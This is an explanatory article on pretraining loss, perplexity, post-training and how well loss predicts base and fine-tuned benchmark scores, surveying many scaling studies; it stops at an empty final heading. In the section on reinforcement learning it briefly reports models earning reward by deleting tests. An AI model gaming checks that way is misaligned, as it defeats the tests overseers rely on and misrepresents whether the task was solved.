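# Pretraining loss, post-training and benchmark scores

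## What are pretraining loss, post-training and a benchmark score?

A large language model is a program that processes text as tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers build the model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the billions of numbers inside it until it predicts a very large body of text well. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow requests. In post-training, they train the base model to answer questions, write code on request or work through long tasks. Researchers and customers compare finished models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers.

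The pretraining loss is the error that remains after the first stage. A developer knows it before post-training begins, so it would be useful if it predicted the finished model's scores. This question has recently become relevant to safety policy too. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare themselves by this measure and let it inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with that company's own curve and some reservations, and pointed out that the loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning.

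### Loss and perplexity

To measure the loss, researchers take held-out text, meaning text that was not in the training data. At each position they look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. The same calculation is done for the other tokens, and the results are averaged. This average is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of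 0.

Perplexity is $\exp(L)$. Its reciprocal, $\exp(-L)$, is easier to interpret because it is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. Losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 correspond to perplexities of 2.69, 2.48 and 2.14, and to typical probabilities of about 0.37, 0.40 and 0.47. The fall of 0.23 nats from the first loss to the last, which looks small on a chart, raises the typical probability from 37% to 47%.

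The average also hides differences between individual predictions. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.15 at the next. Its average loss over the two is 1.00, and a model that gives the right token 0.37 both times has almost the same loss. Every token also has equal weight, so a closing bracket or the second half of a familiar name counts as much as the one digit that determines whether an answer is right.

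Prediction is also a form of compression. An ideal code needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model assigns probability $p$, so a model with a lower loss could compress the same text into a smaller file. Pachocki's argument starts from this equivalence. Measuring the compressed size in bits also allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

### When two losses can be compared

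The test text has to be the same. The AI company Magic measured several open-weight base models on text of its own choosing, and Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) includes these figures for two of them, in bits per byte (lower is better):

| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.406 |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 0.678 | 0.619 |

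DeepSeek's model has three times the loss in the last row as in the first because worked solutions are harder to predict than code, which is repetitive. The order of the two models also changes with the text. They are nearly level on code and papers, but Nemotron is well ahead on the solutions. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote those solutions, so some of that lead may come from similar style. The usual precaution is to keep using one fixed test set. OpenAI did this for its published series, which covers 13 base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

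The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, matters just as much. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Such a model has a loss of exactly $\log V$, which is 11.5 nats for 100,000 tokens and 12.2 for 200,000, though both models are equally useless. The tokenizer also affects the loss of trained models, but less obviously, because longer tokens leave the model fewer predictions to make, each of them harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, worries that OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

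The standard remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which no tokenizer can alter. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from nats per token:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

A model with a loss of 0.90 nats per token, whose tokens average 4 bytes, has a loss of 0.90 / (4 × 0.693), or 0.325 bits per byte. A second model has a loss of 0.95 nats per token, but its tokens average 4.5 bytes, so its loss is 0.305 bits per byte. The second model predicts the text better, despite its higher loss per token. The first could compress a megabyte of the text to about 41 kilobytes, and the second to about 38.

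*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2024 paper on the evaluation software lm-eval, lists bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute that. They tested untrained models on English web text, where a neutral measure would score all vocabulary sizes equally, and found that bits per byte favours a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens over larger and smaller ones. That advantage may not fully persist through training, so the result is a reason to be careful with small differences but hardly a reason to go back to token losses. Comparisons across languages are less reliable. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others, which changes the score even when the model is the same.

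### From base model to finished model

Pretraining minimises $L$ over a very large general corpus. Many developers add a phase called mid-training, which keeps the same objective but uses selected data, such as more code, mathematics or long documents. Mid-training counts as part of making the base model, but the boundary between it and post-training is loose. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), for example, uses the label "SFT/mid-training" for a single step in making the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Because mid-training changes the mix of text, it can lower the loss on code without lowering the loss on novels much.

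SFT is supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step of post-training. The developer collects prompts $x$ with good answers $y$ and raises the probability of those answers. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the model. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the pretraining loss again, applied to chosen answers.

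Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers. The model samples an answer, the answer receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and assigns the rewards. With verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model, testing whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. A model can pass these checks without solving the task. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, mentions models that earn the reward by deleting the tests.

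An RL run that chases reward without restraint can wander a long way from the model it began with, so developers commonly add a penalty. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the objective in essentially this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of RL, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old:

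$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. A divergence of 2 nats means that the answers the model now gives are typically about seven times as probable as they were at the start. The constant $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat. At $\beta = 0.05$, a divergence of 2 nats subtracts 0.1, so a change that causes it lowers the net reward if it raises the share of correct answers by less than ten percentage points.

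SFT and RL do not aim to lower loss on general text. If a web page reads "What is 17 × 24?", the next line may well be another exercise, and a good base model gives that continuation a fair probability. Post-training shifts probability towards "408", which makes the model more useful but probably slightly worse at predicting worksheets. The penalty in RL keeps the model close to one that predicted text well, but it does not measure how well the new model predicts text. "Pretraining loss" therefore always refers to the base model, and a finished chatbot's loss on web pages is a different measurement.

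Post-training has also grown and its methods have changed, so two developers with equally good base models may post-train them very differently. By Lambert's account, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used around 10,000 examples for SFT and 31,000 prompts for RL. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and a short run of RL with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale RL the centre of the process, and in 2026 several developers train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one. In a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, pretraining falls from 67% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

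### Benchmark scores

Some benchmarks need no written answer. On a multiple-choice test, the software can take the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its choice, which also works for base models. Other benchmarks require the model to produce a solution, which a program checks. The basic score on these benchmarks is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. With a right-or-wrong reward, the first term of the RL objective equals pass@1 on the training problems. RL therefore directly optimizes the kind of quantity that benchmarks report, while pretraining affects it only through text prediction.

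Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For one problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent try,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96% on that problem. The formula applies to each problem separately, so putting a benchmark's average pass@1 into it gives wrong answers. For example, a model that always solves one problem and never solves another has an average of 50% for both pass@1 and pass@10. A model that solves each of the two half the time has the same average pass@1 but a pass@10 of 99.9%. The two models differ in coverage, the probability they place on good answers. Researchers dispute whether RL widens coverage or only makes existing successes more frequent.

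A single benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models as scores approach 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model jointly estimates a capability value for each AI model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, using an S-shaped curve to relate capability to expected score. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, and a ten-point difference should represent the same step in capability anywhere on the scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a value, and values can shift a little as new results come in. The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines, so tuning a model to popular benchmarks will inflate its value.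 Both reference models had been through pretraining and post-training, so the scale reflects the combined effect of the two.

Studies that compare loss with scores often report a rank correlation or R². A rank correlation compares only the order of models. It is 1 when loss and score rank them in the same order from best to worst, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fitted line or curve accounts for, with 1 a perfect fit. For a straight line it is the square of the ordinary correlation $r$, so even a moderate $r$ can mean that the line accounts for little of the variation. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined one network that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the GSM8K score was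 −0.30. The sign is as expected, but the square is only 0.09. The correlation is weak partly because the 85 models were all about equally good, and their scores varied little more than those of repeated runs would. The same measure might correlate far more strongly with scores among models of very different strength.

### Three claims about loss

People mean at least three things when they say that loss predicts performance. The most modest claim is that loss predicts a base model's benchmark scores before any post-training. Researchers fit a curve to the losses and scores of earlier base models, then use it to estimate a new model's score from its loss. Kaplan means something like this in calling loss a tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

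A further claim is that loss predicts how models rank after post-training. This can be tested by giving several base models the same SFT and RL and checking whether those with lower loss still score higher. They might not, even if loss predicted every base score perfectly, because post-training can improve one model more than another. The ranking could also hold while the scores themselves became unpredictable, if post-training raised every model's score by some large amount that nobody knew beforehand.

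Models with the same pretraining loss can reach different final scores after different post-training, so the strongest claim about loss, that it alone fixes the final score, is false. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed this by taking one model of 1.5 billion parameters and making three versions, which therefore shared the same pretraining loss. They used SFT on arithmetic puzzles, training one version on solutions that worked forwards from the starting number, one on solutions that worked backwards from the result, and one on a mixture. All three then solved about 80% of short puzzles. After RL on longer puzzles, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, while the mixed version passed 95%. The puzzles are artificial and the model is very small by current standards. The experiment also used only one base model, so it could not test whether loss predicts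 how different base models rank.

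## How well does pretraining loss predict a base model's benchmark scores?

Developers want to know how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. The usual forecast for a base model has two steps, which *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the traditional approach. The first predicts loss from compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The second predicts the benchmark score from the loss. Researchers fit both curves to small, cheap models and then extend them to the large one.

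Compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens. If a developer balances model size and data sensibly, the loss follows a power law:

$$L(C) = E + \lambda\, C^{-\eta}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because no predictor can know for certain how a text continues. The rest of the loss shrinks by the same factor each time compute rises tenfold. For the second step, a common choice is an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

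$$A(L) = g + \frac{m-g}{1+e^{(L-L_0)/s}}$$

In this formula, $g$ is the score from guessing, $m$ is the highest achievable score, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between $g$ and $m$, and $s$ sets how gradually the score rises as loss falls.

### A worked example

Suppose that $E$ is 1.7, that the reducible part of the loss is 1.0 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this part by 0.7. The benchmark has four options per question, with $g$ = 25%, $m$ = 95%, $L_0$ = 2.0 and $s$ = 0.05. These numbers are invented for illustration.

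| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.700 | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 2.400 | 25% |
| 10²² | 2.190 | 27% |
| 10²³ | 2.043 | 46% |
| 10²⁴ | 1.940 | 79% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.868 | 90% |

The loss falls at every step, by a little less each time. The score hardly moves over the first two steps, gains 52 points over the next two, and then slows near its ceiling. A developer whose models stop at 10²² FLOP would have three scores within two points of each other. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score of 25% by about 1.4 points, so the developer could not tell from those scores where the rise begins or how steep it will be, although the three losses would already follow a clear trend.

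One reason for the flat start is that many benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, repeat a simple calculation from earlier work. If an answer has $\ell$ tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of $p$, the whole answer has a probability of $p^{\ell}$. For a 20-token answer, this is 0.08% when $p$ is 0.7, 12% when $p$ is 0.9 and 67% when $p$ is 0.98. Over the same range, the loss per token falls smoothly from 0.36 to 0.11 to 0.02.

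### Thresholds and averages

Sudden rises in benchmark scores first attracted attention when researchers compared models by size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed defining emergence by loss instead. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested each on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. On each benchmark, the results of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal. They found the same pattern in another 28 models with up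 to 6 billion parameters.

Scores rose steadily from the start on eight of the benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) but −0.804 on MMLU. Such correlations somewhat overstate the relationship, because almost any two measures that improve during training would correlate. It is stronger evidence that models of different sizes follow the same curve. The value 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, and a developer whose models are all still above the threshold cannot use their scores to predict how models below it will perform.

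Gadre and colleagues avoided much of this problem by averaging over benchmarks. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. For the second step they used an exponential curve for the average error rate:

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\, e^{-\gamma L}$$

This curve levels off at high loss, where weak models guess, but unlike the S-shape, it does not level off near a perfect score. The researchers fitted it to six small models and predicted the average error of the 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tasks, using about a twentieth of the compute. The prediction was off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error rate, depending on the training text. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, they were off by 26%, 80% and 82%.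 For a true error rate of 30%, an 80% miss would be a forecast of 54% or 6%.

Gadre and colleagues' main forecast of the average covered only 17 of 46 tasks. They chose those on which a model with only 154 million parameters had already beaten guessing by ten points. This left out tasks that were still in the flat part of the curve, although they report that adding such tasks does not invalidate the result. The fit also depended heavily on its largest model, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without that model, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

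Both studies compared models trained under similar conditions, whereas *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public base models from many developers, with different data, tokenizers and architectures. It measured how well each model compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, in bits per character (a measure similar to bits per byte). Across 12 benchmarks, the models' average scores and average bits per character had a correlation of −0.93, and a straight-line fit predicted the average scores with an error of about 3.1 points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but it could easily rank two models of similar strength in the wrong order.

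Huang and colleagues left out models too weak to show the abilities in question, so their straight line covers roughly the steep middle of the S. The relationship was also much weaker when the text didn't match the task, as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Three models in Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than their compression suggested. The researchers found signs that these models' training data included benchmark problems, and excluded them from the mathematics fit.

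Forecasters can match text and task more closely by measuring the loss on the benchmark itself, usually on its correct answers. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) lists Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report among the works that predict such a loss from compute and then predict the score from that loss. This probably makes the second step more accurate, but the forecast no longer uses a general pretraining loss. The fitted numbers also apply only to one benchmark and one kind of model, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* points out.

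### Why single benchmarks are hard to forecast

On a multiple-choice test, the model's choice depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a question with four options where the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right one. If the wrong options share the remaining 0.6 evenly, each has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If one wrong option has 0.5, the model answers incorrectly, even though its loss on the right answer is the same.

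The researchers measured this effect on individual questions in five families of models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share dropped to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the answer options added up to one, and it dropped further when they marked each answer right or wrong. Averaging over a benchmark does not necessarily remove the problem, because a shift in probability between wrong options changes the score only if it changes which option is most probable.

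This may also resolve a disagreement about thresholds. Some researchers had attributed sudden rises in scores to all-or-nothing marking, but Du and colleagues still found the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval with graded measures, such as the probability of the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues observed that the probability of the wrong options tends to rise along with that of the right one. The probability of the right answer can therefore rise steadily while a model's score stays at chance. In *LLMs on the Line*, for example, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that models of one type never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, even though their loss on the correct answers fell along a smooth curve.

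Lourie and colleagues reanalyzed the results that Gadre's group had published for all 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and fell again, showed mostly noise or no trend, or jumped suddenly. The researchers counted sudden jumps as irregular even where an S-shaped curve would describe them, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate. The share also depends on the models, none of which had more than 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models would probably have left the flat region on some of these tasks. The 39% is therefore best read as the share of tasks in this collection whose scores could be forecast from small models.

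Details of the test also matter. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in another large study, and showed three whose trends differed between the studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies used versions of the test that differed in the number of answer options, among other things.

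### How training data changes the relationship

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between pretraining datasets. They compared models trained on two web collections, RedPajama and C4, on CoQA, a benchmark of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on web text, while the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on program code, even though the models and their scores were the same in both comparisons.

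Research on loss-to-loss laws helps to explain this. These laws relate a model's loss on one kind of text to its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections of text and found that a shifted power law describes the relationship:

$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{train}} - E)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

$E$ is again the irreducible loss on the training text. $E_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task that would remain if the model's loss on the training text fell to $E$. The researchers fitted $K$ and $\kappa$ separately for each pair of training text and task. For models trained on ordinary web text and tested on code, the curve flattened, so further reductions in pretraining loss lowered the loss on code by less and less. For many question-answering tasks, the curve became steeper, so later reductions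 in pretraining loss helped more than early ones. The relationships still held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used only one architecture, so they could not compare the effects of data and model design. Mayilvahanan and colleagues made that comparison with more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one factor at a time. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Model size, context length (how much text the model can take into account) and optimizer settings made almost no difference, and the tokenizer usually made little. Even replacing Llama, which is a transformer like most current language models, with Mamba, which is not, had only a small effect. The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens.

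| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, have about the same loss on general text as those trained on C4. But their loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks is at least 0.7 nats lower. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text, yet they predict the correct answers much worse than the FineWeb-Edu models do. Accuracy is even harder to predict than these losses because it also depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options.

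This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that a single line fit models from different developers. They probably found one line because their models differed so much in strength that differences in data looked small, and because they measured compression on text chosen to suit each group of benchmarks.

Models trained on the same data can reach the same loss but differ in how useful they are for other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained two models with 235 million parameters to fill in hidden words, one in the normal way and one with an added objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. Their losses were nearly identical, at 3.204 and 3.206. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal representations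 reached 89.9% accuracy with the normal model but 83.1% with the other. In further experiments, larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

These experiments show that loss alone does not determine what a model has learned, but they are weaker evidence about the prompted scores of ordinary base models. The differences were clearest near the minimum loss, and Du and colleagues argue that large language models are still far from that point. Training a classifier is also closer to fine-tuning than to prompting a base model.

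### Work from 2026

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the idea that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They mostly assume it, citing results from Mayilvahanan and colleagues that concerned losses on answers more than abilities. Their own main finding is about the first step of the forecast, which is predicting loss from model size and data. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they found no usable power law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. Poorly tuned small models can therefore spoil the loss prediction that a benchmark forecast depends on.

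For the second step, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed S-shaped (logistic) curve with a small neural network that learns from the histories of many public models. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy missed by 1.99% on average, against 3.56% for logistic curves. The network also receives the model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, so the improvement suggests average loss leaves out useful information. Other researchers predict accuracy from compute without using loss. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when training conditions are controlled.

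Pretraining loss predicts base models' benchmark scores well if the models share a data mix, the scores are averaged over many benchmarks that the models have begun to solve, and the models range widely in strength. A developer comparing successive sizes of its own model can meet all three conditions. Comparisons between companies' models usually don't meet the first, because each company trains on its own data.

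## Does a lower pretraining loss mean a better model after supervised fine-tuning?

A lower pretraining loss is a good sign of better performance after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the models differ greatly in size. It is much less reliable among models of the same size, and in several experiments the models with lower loss tended to perform slightly worse after SFT. All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

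### Fifty versions of one model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, for 100 billion tokens each. They varied the mixture of web pages, code, books and reference works, the length of the documents, and whether each document had a label for its source. They also used five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and seven training objectives. The objectives were next-token prediction, span corruption (in which the model fills in short hidden stretches of text), and five variants or mixtures of these.

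The researchers then fine-tuned every version on the training sets of three groups of benchmarks: five tests of commonsense reasoning, four sets of questions that come with a retrieved document, and two sets of questions to answer from memory. The 50 versions form 1,225 pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the version that did better on some measure before SFT also had the higher average score after it, which would happen half the time by chance.

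| Measure before SFT | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Span-corruption perplexity | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot score, with a document | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
| Classifier using all five | 75.3% | 72.7% | 75.3% |

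A few-shot score is the base model's benchmark score when its prompt includes a few solved examples. The classifier is a small statistical model that the researchers trained on 60% of the versions and tested on the rest.

Picking the version with lower ordinary perplexity was the wrong choice in 62% to 67% of pairs. Always picking the one with higher ordinary perplexity would have worked about as well as relying on span-corruption perplexity. Using few-shot scores on questions that came with a document cut the error rate to between 23% and 30%. But few-shot scores on questions to be answered from memory were less accurate than guessing, even for predicting fine-tuned scores on those same questions.

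Many of the versions were nearly equal after SFT. On questions with a document, all 50 scored between 46.6 and 49.0. Chance differences between equal models don't explain an accuracy below 50%, because they would push a predictor's accuracy towards 50%. Perplexity also did worse as the gap between two versions grew, while the classifier's accuracy rose from about 50% for the closest fifth of pairs to about 90% for the furthest fifth. In what appears to be an error in the published results, one version scored 0.15 on questions answered from memory, while every other version scored above 34. That version appears in only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, too few to explain perplexity's low accuracy.

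The mix of training objectives partly explains this result. Versions trained on next-token prediction tend to have lower next-token perplexity, but span corruption seems to prepare a model better for this kind of fine-tuning. The version with the best commonsense score after SFT, 75.4, used only span corruption in the continued training. It gave the right next token a typical probability of 0.306, the lowest of all 50. One of the versions with the highest probability, 0.395, scored 69.8. Most developers train on next-token prediction alone, so this part of the result matters less to them.

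Perplexity also failed to predict fine-tuned scores among versions with the same objective. Under all seven objectives, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 made perplexity worse but improved the fine-tuned scores in all three groups. With next-token prediction, the typical probability fell from 0.395 to 0.388, while the three scores rose by about 1, 1 and 3 points. These runs all continued from an existing model, so the higher learning rate may have hurt perplexity by moving the parameters further from a good starting point.

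### Learning-rate decay

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the learning rate more directly, with models trained from scratch. Developers usually lower the rate during pretraining, which is called decay. At a high rate, the parameters bounce between the sides of a narrow valley in the loss. A lower rate makes the steps smaller, so the parameters settle near the bottom and the loss falls.

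The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they compared a constant learning rate with three shapes of decay, each ending at either zero or 10% of the maximum. They then fine-tuned every model for one pass over the Tülu 3 SFT data. For each model, they tried fine-tuning learning rates from 0.0000005 to 0.001 and kept the rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses to the same instructions.

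In the table, "lowest-loss decay" is the schedule with decay that reached the lowest loss, and "best decay" is the one that scored highest after SFT.

| Model and training tokens | Loss, constant rate | Loss, lowest-loss decay | SFT score, constant rate | SFT score, lowest-loss decay | SFT score, best decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion | 2.431 | 2.360 | 54.4 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| 8B, 500 billion | 2.119 | 1.992 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
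| 1B, 2 trillion | 2.625 | 2.577 | 50.4 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| 1B, 350 billion + 150 billion mid-training | 2.335 | 2.273 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 8B, 500 billion + 225 billion mid-training | 2.009 | 1.907 | 44.7 | 42.2 | 43.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion + 500 billion mid-training | 2.254 | 2.199 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 32.8 |

The SFT score in the first three rows is the average of AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The last three rows add four more benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row. The constant rate never gave the lowest loss, but it gave the best average after SFT in all six settings.

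The constant rate's lead over the best decay schedule in average score was only 0.3 to 1.4 points, and Yano and colleagues report no repeated runs. The smallest of these leads could easily be chance, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single gap. The results also varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. For the 8B model with mid-training, the constant rate beat the best decay schedule by 7.4 points on GSM8K but lost to it by 6.6 points on MMLU and 5.6 on AlpacaEval. In the last row, most of the lead comes from GSM8K. A developer who cared mainly about broad knowledge might still prefer decay.

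### Sharpness

The loss describes a single point, the values that the parameters have when pretraining ends. SFT moves the parameters away from that point, so the outcome also depends on how the model responds to being moved. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\delta$ for a small change to them, the new loss on the pretraining text is approximately

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

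Here $g$ is the slope of the loss and $H$ its curvature. If the change is random noise of typical size $\lambda$ in every parameter, the slope term averages to zero and the expected loss is

$$L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

$\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all the parameters. Researchers call it sharpness, although some define sharpness as the largest curvature in any direction. Suppose that model A has a loss of 2.40 and a sharpness of 1, while model B has a lower loss of 2.36 but a sharpness of 3. (The numbers are invented.)

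| Size of change, λ | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.400 | 2.360 |
| 0.1 | 2.405 | 2.375 |
| 0.2 | 2.420 | 2.420 |
| 0.3 | 2.445 | 2.495 |

Model B is better until the change reaches 0.2, and worse beyond that.

Yano and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate left their 1B models two to three times as sharp as keeping it constant did. Across the seven schedules, sharpness correlated at −0.71 with the score after SFT. Seven models are too few to establish a general relationship, but the negative correlation fits the explanation.

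### Longer pretraining

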